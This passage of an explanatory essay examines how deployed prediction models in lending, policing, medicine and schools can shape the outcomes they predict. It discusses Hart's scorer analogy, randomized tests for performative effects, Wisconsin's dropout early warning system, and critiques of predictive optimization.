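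Suppose a high interest rate makes a man default in March, but he would have lost his job and defaulted in June whatever the rate. His default is operative. Duarte and Fonseca compared default rates over two years, so he would count as a defaulter on either side of their cutoff. Their figure of at least 13% for the self-fulfilling part of the relationship therefore leaves out defaults like his.

A regulator who wants to reduce the number of defaults can ignore operative predictions, since preventing them would not change the total. But Mertens argues in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* that nobody can learn from predictions of either kind. Suppose two brain tests each predict a poor outcome for 100 patients. Even with full treatment, 95 of the patients in the first group would have had a poor outcome, compared with 60 in the second. If doctors withdraw life support from everyone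 with a bad result, both tests will have a perfect record, and the hospital cannot discover that the first led to five avoidable deaths and the second to 40.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

King and Mertens call such cases "errors without error signals". Their example is a group of police captains who receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots from the same software. A bug has made the forecasts random, but nobody knows this. One captain sends more officers to the predicted hotspots. Another keeps the number of officers there the same and only rotates who goes, to share the difficult work. A third keeps officers away from the hotspots to reduce their stress.

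With invented numbers, suppose that every area has 100 offenses a month and that police normally record 40 of them.

| Response to a predicted hotspot | Actual offenses | Recorded in hotspots | Recorded elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| More officers | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Same number of officers | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Fewer officers | 100 | 20 | 40 |

The captain who rotates her officers will see that the forecasts are useless and may complain to the data scientists, while the captain who sends more officers will see the forecasts confirmed and may trust them more the next month. King and Mertens call this growing trust a credibility feedback loop. It can happen even if nobody retrains the model, unlike the feedback Ensign and colleagues studied.

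It is also hard to hold anyone responsible. If a resident complains about the additional patrols, the data scientists can reply that they only forecast crime, and the captain can reply that she only acted on the forecast. King and Mertens say that both make a "process mistake", which means treating something as independent of their work when their work affects it. They criticize business advice to separate statisticians from the managers who use their forecasts, because neither group is then likely to notice this effect.

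The argument is convincing for the coma patients, since withdrawing life support makes the prediction come true every time. Most institutions have less influence over the outcome. If a lender predicts that 60% of a group will default, raises their interest rates, and then finds that only 45% default, it will notice that its forecast was wrong. King and Mertens accept that the captain who sends more officers may receive a weak error signal. But retraining will remove that signal by bringing the forecast into line with the new defaults.

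King and Mertens are too optimistic in thinking that self-defeating predictions at least alert people to a problem. A captain who keeps officers away from hotspots would see the same disappointing records even if the software were excellent. An institution can infer from a mismatch between forecast and records that something is wrong, but not whether the forecast is to blame.

### Hart's scorer

The definitions of default and crime used so far do not mention the prediction. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law*, helps with cases in which an official's decision is part of the fact. It responds to the claim that the law is whatever the courts say it is.

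He compares a court to the scorer in a game. In many games, players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. If they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, their own statements of the score no longer affect the result, but the rule stays the same and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If she records a run in cricket when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but she has still made a mistake.

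A spectator with a bet on the game might predict the scorer's rulings, perhaps by noticing that she favors the home team. A player who says what the score is normally applies the scoring rule unofficially instead. The scorer can't be predicting her own rulings, because a forecast of her decision would give her no guidance in deciding whether to record a run. Hart makes the same point about judges. A lawyer advising a client may see legal rules as predictions of court decisions, but the court can't see them that way.

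Models of default can resemble either the player or the spectator. Software that counts the days since a missed payment applies the rule, as a player does. A model trained on the bank's past labels predicts what the bank will record. It may be very accurate because the bank follows its rule, much as a spectator can predict that a chess player will move a bishop diagonally. If regulators move the threshold from 90 days to 180, programmers can immediately update the counting software by changing one number, but the trained model will keep predicting default under the old threshold until it is retrained on new labels.

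Sometimes the best anyone can do is predict the official's decision. Hart thought every rule has a core of settled meaning and a vague edge. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that he accepted judges' limited power to create law where existing law gives no answer. Outside the core, he wrote, a guarded prediction of the court's decision is often the only useful answer to what the law is. In borderline cases of "unlikely to pay", there may be no better answer than a forecast of the loan officer's decision.

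### When the score becomes the criterion

Hart also imagines a game called "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The players could then only predict her choices, and it would make no sense to call her mistaken.

Some categories based on scores already work much like this. If "subprime" means having a credit score between 500 and 600, a woman with a score of 560 is subprime, and no later event can show otherwise, although her score can still be an inaccurate estimate of her chance of default.

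Suppose a county defines a "high-risk" defendant as one who scores 8 or more on a certain tool. Every defendant with such a score is high-risk and no one else is, so the tool is 100% accurate. It would be just as accurate if a programmer replaced its formula with a random number generator. The tool also meets Nozick's condition 3, because a defendant who was not high-risk would not have had such a score. But the tool is right by definition, so its accuracy doesn't show that it has detected anything about the defendants.

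The wording of the rule determines whether a classification can be mistaken. If the rule refers to the score that the formula gives for a defendant's true age and record, a clerk who types the wrong age can cause him to be misclassified as high-risk, which gives him grounds for an appeal. If it refers to the number on the printout, the same typing error makes him high-risk, and correcting it changes his status instead of revealing what it was all along.

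A rule can be bad even if nobody misapplies it. The county presumably wants to prevent violence. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 high-risk defendants would be violent if released, and a different rule would have selected 1,000 defendants of whom 250 would be violent. The county's rule is then poor for its purpose, and the county can't find this out by checking scores against the "high-risk" label. It needs facts about violence, which its definition of "high-risk" didn't create.

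An institution may also reach this point without changing its official rules. Hart thought a game would turn into scorer's discretion if the scorer ignored the scoring rule often enough and the players accepted this. If European loan officers always followed the score, and no manager or supervisor ever treated the result as a mistake, the score would in practice decide who was in default by judgment, even though the law still referred to the bank's opinion.

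Frequent agreement between officials and the recommendations they receive doesn't prove that the recommendations are producing the property. The judges in Steadman's study may have followed the psychiatrists' recommendations so often because they found them persuasive. A better test is whether officials would accept evidence that a recommendation was wrong.

### Facts that exist once the rules are fixed

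Hart's example of the scorer supports the reassuring view that although people choose the rules behind institutional facts, once they have chosen them, the facts are as objective as any others and a model can track them. For example, once legislators have set the limit for late payments, a bank can be wrong about whether a borrower has passed it.

This seems right about records of past events, but a fact can be objective and still be caused by the lender. Any auditor could confirm that the woman who borrowed at 40% defaulted, but she would have repaid at 20%. A fixed definition of default still lets the interest rate vary, just as a fixed definition of burglary still lets the number of patrols vary.

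A defender of the view can add the terms of the loan to the prediction. "She will default on a one-year loan at 40%" was true before anyone gave her a score, and a lender that knew enough about her finances could have tracked it. This reply works well when default is defined by the number of days a payment is overdue, though it makes the lender's task harder, because the lender now has to predict what would happen on terms it may never have offered to people like her. The reply works less well when default depends on a loan officer's judgment that she is unlikely to pay. If the officer relies on the score in making that judgment, a full statement of the conditions would have to include the score.

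### Models that make what they claim to find

The opposite view is that deployed models mainly create the patterns they seem to discover. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, by De Unánue and Sobrino, argues for this view in 13 theses based partly on 15 years of work with governments. In one of their examples, a prosecutor's office uses scores to decide which cases deserve attention. Staff then interview more witnesses and analyze more evidence in the high-scoring cases, which changes how strong those cases are. De Unánue and Sobrino conclude that such models are tools for intervention rather than attempts to describe the world accurately. They want institutions to judge a model by comparing its effects with those of the organization's previous practice.

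Their first thesis is that a well-trained model is the best available summary of a system's "exploitable regularities", given the data. They therefore accept that such regularities exist, which is a milder position than the claim that models produce the properties they detect.

Those regularities are a problem for anyone who wants to talk about a model's effects instead of what it tracks. Suppose a county can offer mental health care to 100 people, and the care prevents half of the arrests that would otherwise have happened. If the county chooses people at random and 10 of them would have been arrested without it, the care prevents five arrests. If the county uses a model that picks 40 such people, the care prevents 20. Since the care is the same in both cases, the model has better effects only because it better tracks who would have been arrested without help.

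Evidence on credit is also against the stronger view. Credit scores predicted default on federal student loans even though they did not affect the price of those loans, and Duarte and Fonseca detected no self-fulfilling defaults among people with clean records.

Supporters can answer that earlier scores had already helped to shape those students' finances. This may well be true, but it is a different claim, because a model today can track a property that institutions helped to produce in the past. A doctor can correctly diagnose lead poisoning that a landlord caused, and a lender can correctly identify debts that other lenders helped to create.

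De Unánue and Sobrino also address the objection that, if using a model changes the system, any test of the model is out of date as soon as the institution starts using it. They propose looking for a performatively stable model, continuing to monitor it, and giving someone the authority to change its objectives. Stability is not very reassuring, since the only stable model in the example by Miller and colleagues was also the worst one available. Continued monitoring is sensible, but if it means comparing predictions with outcomes, it won't detect self-fulfilling predictions.

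### Nothing about people apart from the policy

A third view, between these two, is that a model tracks how people fare under a given policy and nothing about them apart from it. De Unánue and Sobrino come close to this view when they write that models reveal "their interaction with the system, not the system itself". A lender that has always charged 40% interest knows who defaults at that rate, but on this view it is a mistake to infer that those people are unreliable.

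Consider three women who each borrow $1,000 for a year.

| Amount she can set aside | At 20% (owes $1,200) | At 40% (owes $1,400) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Repays | Repays |
| $1,300 | Repays | Defaults |
| $1,100 | Defaults | Defaults |

The woman with $1,300 has that amount in both columns, although whether she defaults depends on the policy. The amount and the interest rate together explain both outcomes. A model that estimated the amount from her wages and rent could predict what would happen at 30%, even if no lender had ever charged that rate. If models tracked nothing independent of the policy, a score developed from ordinary commercial loans should have been useless for federal student loans, which had quite different terms.

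Someone who holds this view can point out that the lender's labels do not contain the $1,300. At 40%, the women with $1,300 and $1,100 are both labeled 1, so telling them apart does not help a model fit those labels. The model might still tell them apart if the features that separate the women with $1,500 from the rest also separate the other two, but its accuracy at 40% would not show whether it did.

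The three women are also in the same order in both columns only because nothing but the price has changed. Other changes, such as a new repayment schedule, can reverse an order. For example, a farmer might receive all his income at the October harvest, while a clerk can spare $110 a month but never manages to save it. Each owes $1,200 over a calendar year. If the lender collects $100 a month, the clerk repays and the farmer defaults by spring. If it collects the whole amount in November, the farmer repays and the clerk defaults. A model could track the lasting habits and incomes of both, but neither is the better risk until the lender has chosen a schedule.

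The view is therefore too strong as a claim about what a model can track, but it is a good warning about what past outcomes can prove. A lender that had only collected monthly payments would have years of accurate records of farmers defaulting, but no evidence in them that the same farmers could have paid in November.

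## How to test and redesign a model whose use affects its target

A lender that has only collected monthly payments has to let some farmers try paying in November instead to find out whether they can. Rechecking a model's accuracy once it is in use cannot replace such a test, because the model's harmful effects can raise its accuracy and its beneficial effects can lower it.

### An accurate model that shortens lives

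*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows. The model correctly predicts worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who were benefiting.

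With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumors.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumors | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Only patients with fast-growing tumors | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |

The hospital's new policy is the second row. Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC improves.

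The opposite mistake is also possible. If doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, the model will look less accurate than before. A hospital that dropped it for that reason would put those patients back at risk.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the simplest case, with two groups of patients and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. They show that the change in AUC is informative once we know which of these policies the hospital followed.

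| Before the model | With the model, doctors treat | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | Patients with poor prospects | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody treated | Patients with poor prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Patients with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody treated | Patients with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |

Few real hospitals start from such a simple policy, so the table is better as a warning than as a diagnostic tool.

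Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model was calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated in use, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome. Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, although they conclude otherwise. In the last row of the first table, the model stays calibrated and nobody lives longer, but 100 patients avoid the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them. The result also holds only if nobody retrains the model. In the second row, retraining would lower the forecast for fast-growing tumors from 40% to 20%, and the harmful model would be calibrated again.

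### Hiding the score from some of the staff

A lender can calculate a score for every borrower but show staff the scores for only a random half. Suppose that in the half with hidden scores, everyone pays the same interest rate, and 30% of low scorers and 10% of high scorers default. The scores must be tracking some difference between the borrowers, because nobody has acted on them. If 40% of low scorers default in the half whose scores staff see, using the scores has caused the extra 10 percentage points.

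Staff who see some scores may start to guess the rest, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomizing which caregivers have access to the model. They prefer this to comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model, since other things may change at the same time.

American schools have tried this with early warning systems for dropout. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a federal trial of 73 schools with about 38,000 students, in which roughly half the schools received such a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

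The main drawback of such trials is their size. Students at the same school tend to have similar results, so each additional student from a school adds little information. If schools accounted for 5% of the variation in an outcome, 38,000 students in 73 schools would be about as informative as 1,400 students assigned individually.

Hiding scores is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether using them helps. It becomes unethical once there is good evidence that using them prevents serious harm. Even before then, a child-welfare agency could hardly ignore a score suggesting that a child was in immediate danger.

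### Assigning predictions by coin toss

*Actions Have Consequences*, published in July 2026, proposes a test that randomizes the prediction itself:

1. For each person, a fair coin decides whether the prediction is 0 or 1.
2. The institution treats the person as it would treat anyone with that prediction.
3. Once the outcomes are known, an analyst compares the share of 1s in the two groups.
4. If chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 5% of the time, according to a chi-squared test, the analyst concludes that predictions affect outcomes.

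It is essential to assign people to the two groups by coin flip, because a real model would put different kinds of people in each group, and their outcomes would differ even if nobody acted on the predictions. An institution can run this test before building a model.

The paper also estimates how many people each group needs:

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

Here, s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them. If 10% of people default when the lender predicts repayment and 30% when it predicts default, N is 31. For rates of 40% and 43.2%, a difference as large as the one in the study of the 14-day inquiry rule, N is about 1,820. These samples are too small for a dependable test, because the expected result is only borderline significant and the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Having an 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly twice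 as many people.

Most of the paper's experiments add invented reactions to six public datasets, on subjects such as diabetes and loans. The exception uses records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion store that had placed some recommended items on the left, center or right of the page at random. The test treats the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position affected men's clicks but had no detectable effect on women's. The paper therefore used random samples of the women's data to measure false alarms, which occurred at most 4% of the time. In the men's data, the test found the effect in 5% of samples of 1,000, 9% of samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000. The effect was hard to detect because it was tiny and clicks were very rare. But a position on a page is an action rather than a forecast, so the study is better evidence of how the statistical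 test performs than of how people react to predictions.

The test compares only averages. If a high interest rate caused 50 defaults among one kind of borrower and prevented 50 among another, the test would show no effect. It also doesn't show whether the predictions changed how borrowers paid or only loan officers' opinions of the borrowers. A lender can separate these effects by randomizing twice, once for the interest rate and once for whether the officer sees the prediction.

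The ethical limits are stricter than for hiding a score, because chance decides how the institution treats people. A hospital should not choose at random between curative and palliative care for a patient it could save. *Actions Have Consequences* suggests that it may be wrong to deploy a model at all if an effect is too subtle to detect with an acceptable number of people and no other method can detect it. Lenders can run a test that leaves nobody worse off by lowering the interest rate for a random selection of people they would otherwise charge more, as the South African lender did. The lender gives up some interest and has to wait for the loans to end.

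### A cutoff in Wisconsin

Comparing people on either side of an existing cutoff is cheaper, and it raises fewer ethical problems because the institution treats everyone as it would have anyway. But the comparison uses only people close to the cutoff, so it needs many records and reveals little about people far from it.

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labeled the student low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo and colleagues examined its predictions for about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80.

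The system labeled a student high-risk if the estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of about three points, was below 78.5%. The state advised schools to attend to these students first. Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 students within one point of this threshold in districts that used the system. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. Being labeled moderate-risk instead of low-risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, and that interval also included zero.

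The system therefore predicted well, but the estimate doesn't show whether using it helped. A gain of 4.8 points would be worth having, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. If the effect was small, one plausible reason is that schools didn't know what to do with the labels. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state gave them no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and kept no systematic record of what they did.

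The AUC was lower than the 0.86 estimated in earlier work on the system, but the difference doesn't show whether schools rescued some of the students most at risk or the model did worse on new students.

The scores also ranked students unfairly. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the system estimated about 35% for white students and about 60% for other students. A school that worked through the list from the bottom would have reached the white students first.

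Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state didn't need individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on data about schools and districts, then compared the 11% of students each model rated most at risk. On-time graduation was 61% in the group chosen using all the data and 68% in the other. If help adds five points to any student's chance of graduating, it does as much good in either group.

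That conclusion depends on help having the same effect on everyone. If help instead prevented a quarter of dropouts in each group, it would prevent about 98 per 1,000 students in the first group and 80 in the second. Still, the gap is modest, and a list of schools allows for help such as smaller classes, which no school can provide for one student. But the list would miss struggling students at good schools.

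### How far a predictor can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a company can change the people its system covers. For each change the company could make to its system, the analyst works out how far each person's data would move and averages this over everyone. The company's performative power is the largest of these averages:

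P = max over f of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is person u's data now, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the company made change f.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers, and the most disruptive change it could make would cause 60 who would have repaid to default and 20 who would have defaulted to repay. Eighty outcomes change, so the lender's power is 0.08. An experiment would reveal only that the default rate had risen by four percentage points, which proves that the power is at least 0.04. Any single experiment gives a minimum in this way. Hardt and colleagues use an existing study of search advertising to estimate that a search engine's power over clicks is at least 0.0048 per ad view, 21% above the baseline. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) describes a browser extension the researchers built to rearrange search results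 at random, which let them measure such power without the search company's help.

The measure counts a new default the same as a new repayment, so it shows how strong an effect is but not whether it is good. Its main use is to show when the problem can be ignored. Hardt and colleagues prove that the accuracy a company can gain by steering people is at most its power times a constant. A lender with almost no power can therefore safely judge its models on past data.

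In one theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, and two companies that offer interchangeable services have none. Competition may protect borrowers less than this suggests, because if every lender buys the same score, a borrower cannot escape it by changing lenders. In that case, the company to investigate is the one that produces the score.

### Forecasts for a named decision

Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest making a separate forecast for each interest rate. The model would then predict, for example, whether a borrower will default if offered 12%, instead of just whether she will default. This can change which loan the lender offers.

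Suppose an applicant wants to borrow $1,000 for a year. Her chance of default is 10% at 12% interest and 30% at 24%, and she would repay nothing if she defaulted. The lender can expect $1,008 back at the lower rate (0.9 × $1,120) and only $868 at the higher one (0.7 × $1,240). A model trained on similar people who paid 24% would give her a score of 0.3, which seems to justify charging her 24%. Forecasting her default risk separately at each rate would show the lender that the cheaper loan is better for both of them.

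To make these forecasts, the lender needs records of similar people at both rates, and it has to know why each person got their rate. If loan officers gave the low rate of 12% to applicants who impressed them in person, and those applicants were in fact more likely to repay, the model will overstate how much the low rate improves repayment. Varying rates at random solves this, with the same costs and ethical limits as the coin toss.

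Kim and Perdomo's method for learning how outcomes depend on predictions also needs random assignment, but the amount of data it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals a school wants to compare. Comparing 1,000 goals therefore doesn't take 1,000 times as much data as comparing one. A version of the method also works when the mix of students changes.

A forecast of what will happen under a specified decision should usually stay useful longer than one that depends on how people respond to it. Suppose a school gives tutors to students whose predicted chance of graduating is 0.3, but next year it can't afford tutors. What the school learned about the effect of predicting 0.3 is then out of date. Its estimates of how students do with and without a tutor are still useful.

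Some targets also combine outcomes that need to be predicted separately. Coston and colleagues point out that judges deciding on release before trial consider both whether a defendant will miss court and whether the police will arrest him for a new crime. A tool that predicts "pretrial failure", meaning either one, could score two defendants at 30% when the first has a 28% chance of missing court and a 2% chance of a new arrest, and the second has chances of 5% and 25%. A text message reminder might be enough for the first defendant but would do little for the second, whose main risk is a new arrest.

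Separating the targets can also show what a score affects. If a bank records missed payments separately from its officers' opinions, and showing officers the score changes only the opinions, then the score has not made anyone pay later. But each separate outcome is rarer than the combined one. Among 1,000 people like the first defendant, there would be 300 failures but only 20 new arrests, so estimates of arrest would be much less precise. Someone also has to decide how many missed court dates are as bad as one arrest, whereas developers who use the combined label implicitly treat them as equal.

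### Whether to predict at all

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) doubt that redesign can fix most of these systems. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They argue that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

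Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to using predictive models to make decisions about people. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and the label may not match what people care about. The people a model scores may differ from those in its training data, and many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Technical fixes can't remove differences in accuracy between groups. A proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation saves. People also game the model. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight consequential systems, and found at least partial evidence for all seven objections in each system.

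Supporters of prediction answer that some decisions require only a prediction. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which depends on the chance of rain but cannot affect it. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real system for which this was true.

Eight systems chosen for their importance can't establish how often predictive optimization fails, and "partial evidence" is a weak standard. But the first objection applies well to Wisconsin, where an accurate ranking of students had no clear benefit. Ranking whole schools, as Perdomo and colleagues suggest, would fall outside Wang and colleagues' definition of predictive optimization because it doesn't single out individuals.

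The most common defense of these systems is that the alternative, human judgment, is also biased and opaque, as well as inconsistent and expensive. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter that shares two authors with *Against Predictive Optimization*, rejects the comparison. Lenders and universities rarely let one person decide alone. They have rules, give reasons and allow challenges because individual judgment is unreliable, so a model should have to match the whole procedure.

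This is a good argument for giving people reasons and a way to appeal. It doesn't show that the older procedures make better decisions, which a trial could test. Simple formulas that people can work out by hand are another option besides a model or an official's instinct. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that, across a range of tasks, these formulas are about as accurate as machine learning.

Wang and colleagues want developers to have to show that their systems are not harmful, rather than critics to show that they are. That seems fair for a new system, since its developers can run a trial before anyone relies on it. But human predictions need testing too. Nobody could check the psychiatrists' predictions about the Baxstrom patients until a court ruling forced the state to move them. A model is easier to test because a hospital can calculate a score and keep it from the staff, while a psychiatrist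 who has decided that a patient is dangerous will find it hard to treat him as if she had no opinion.
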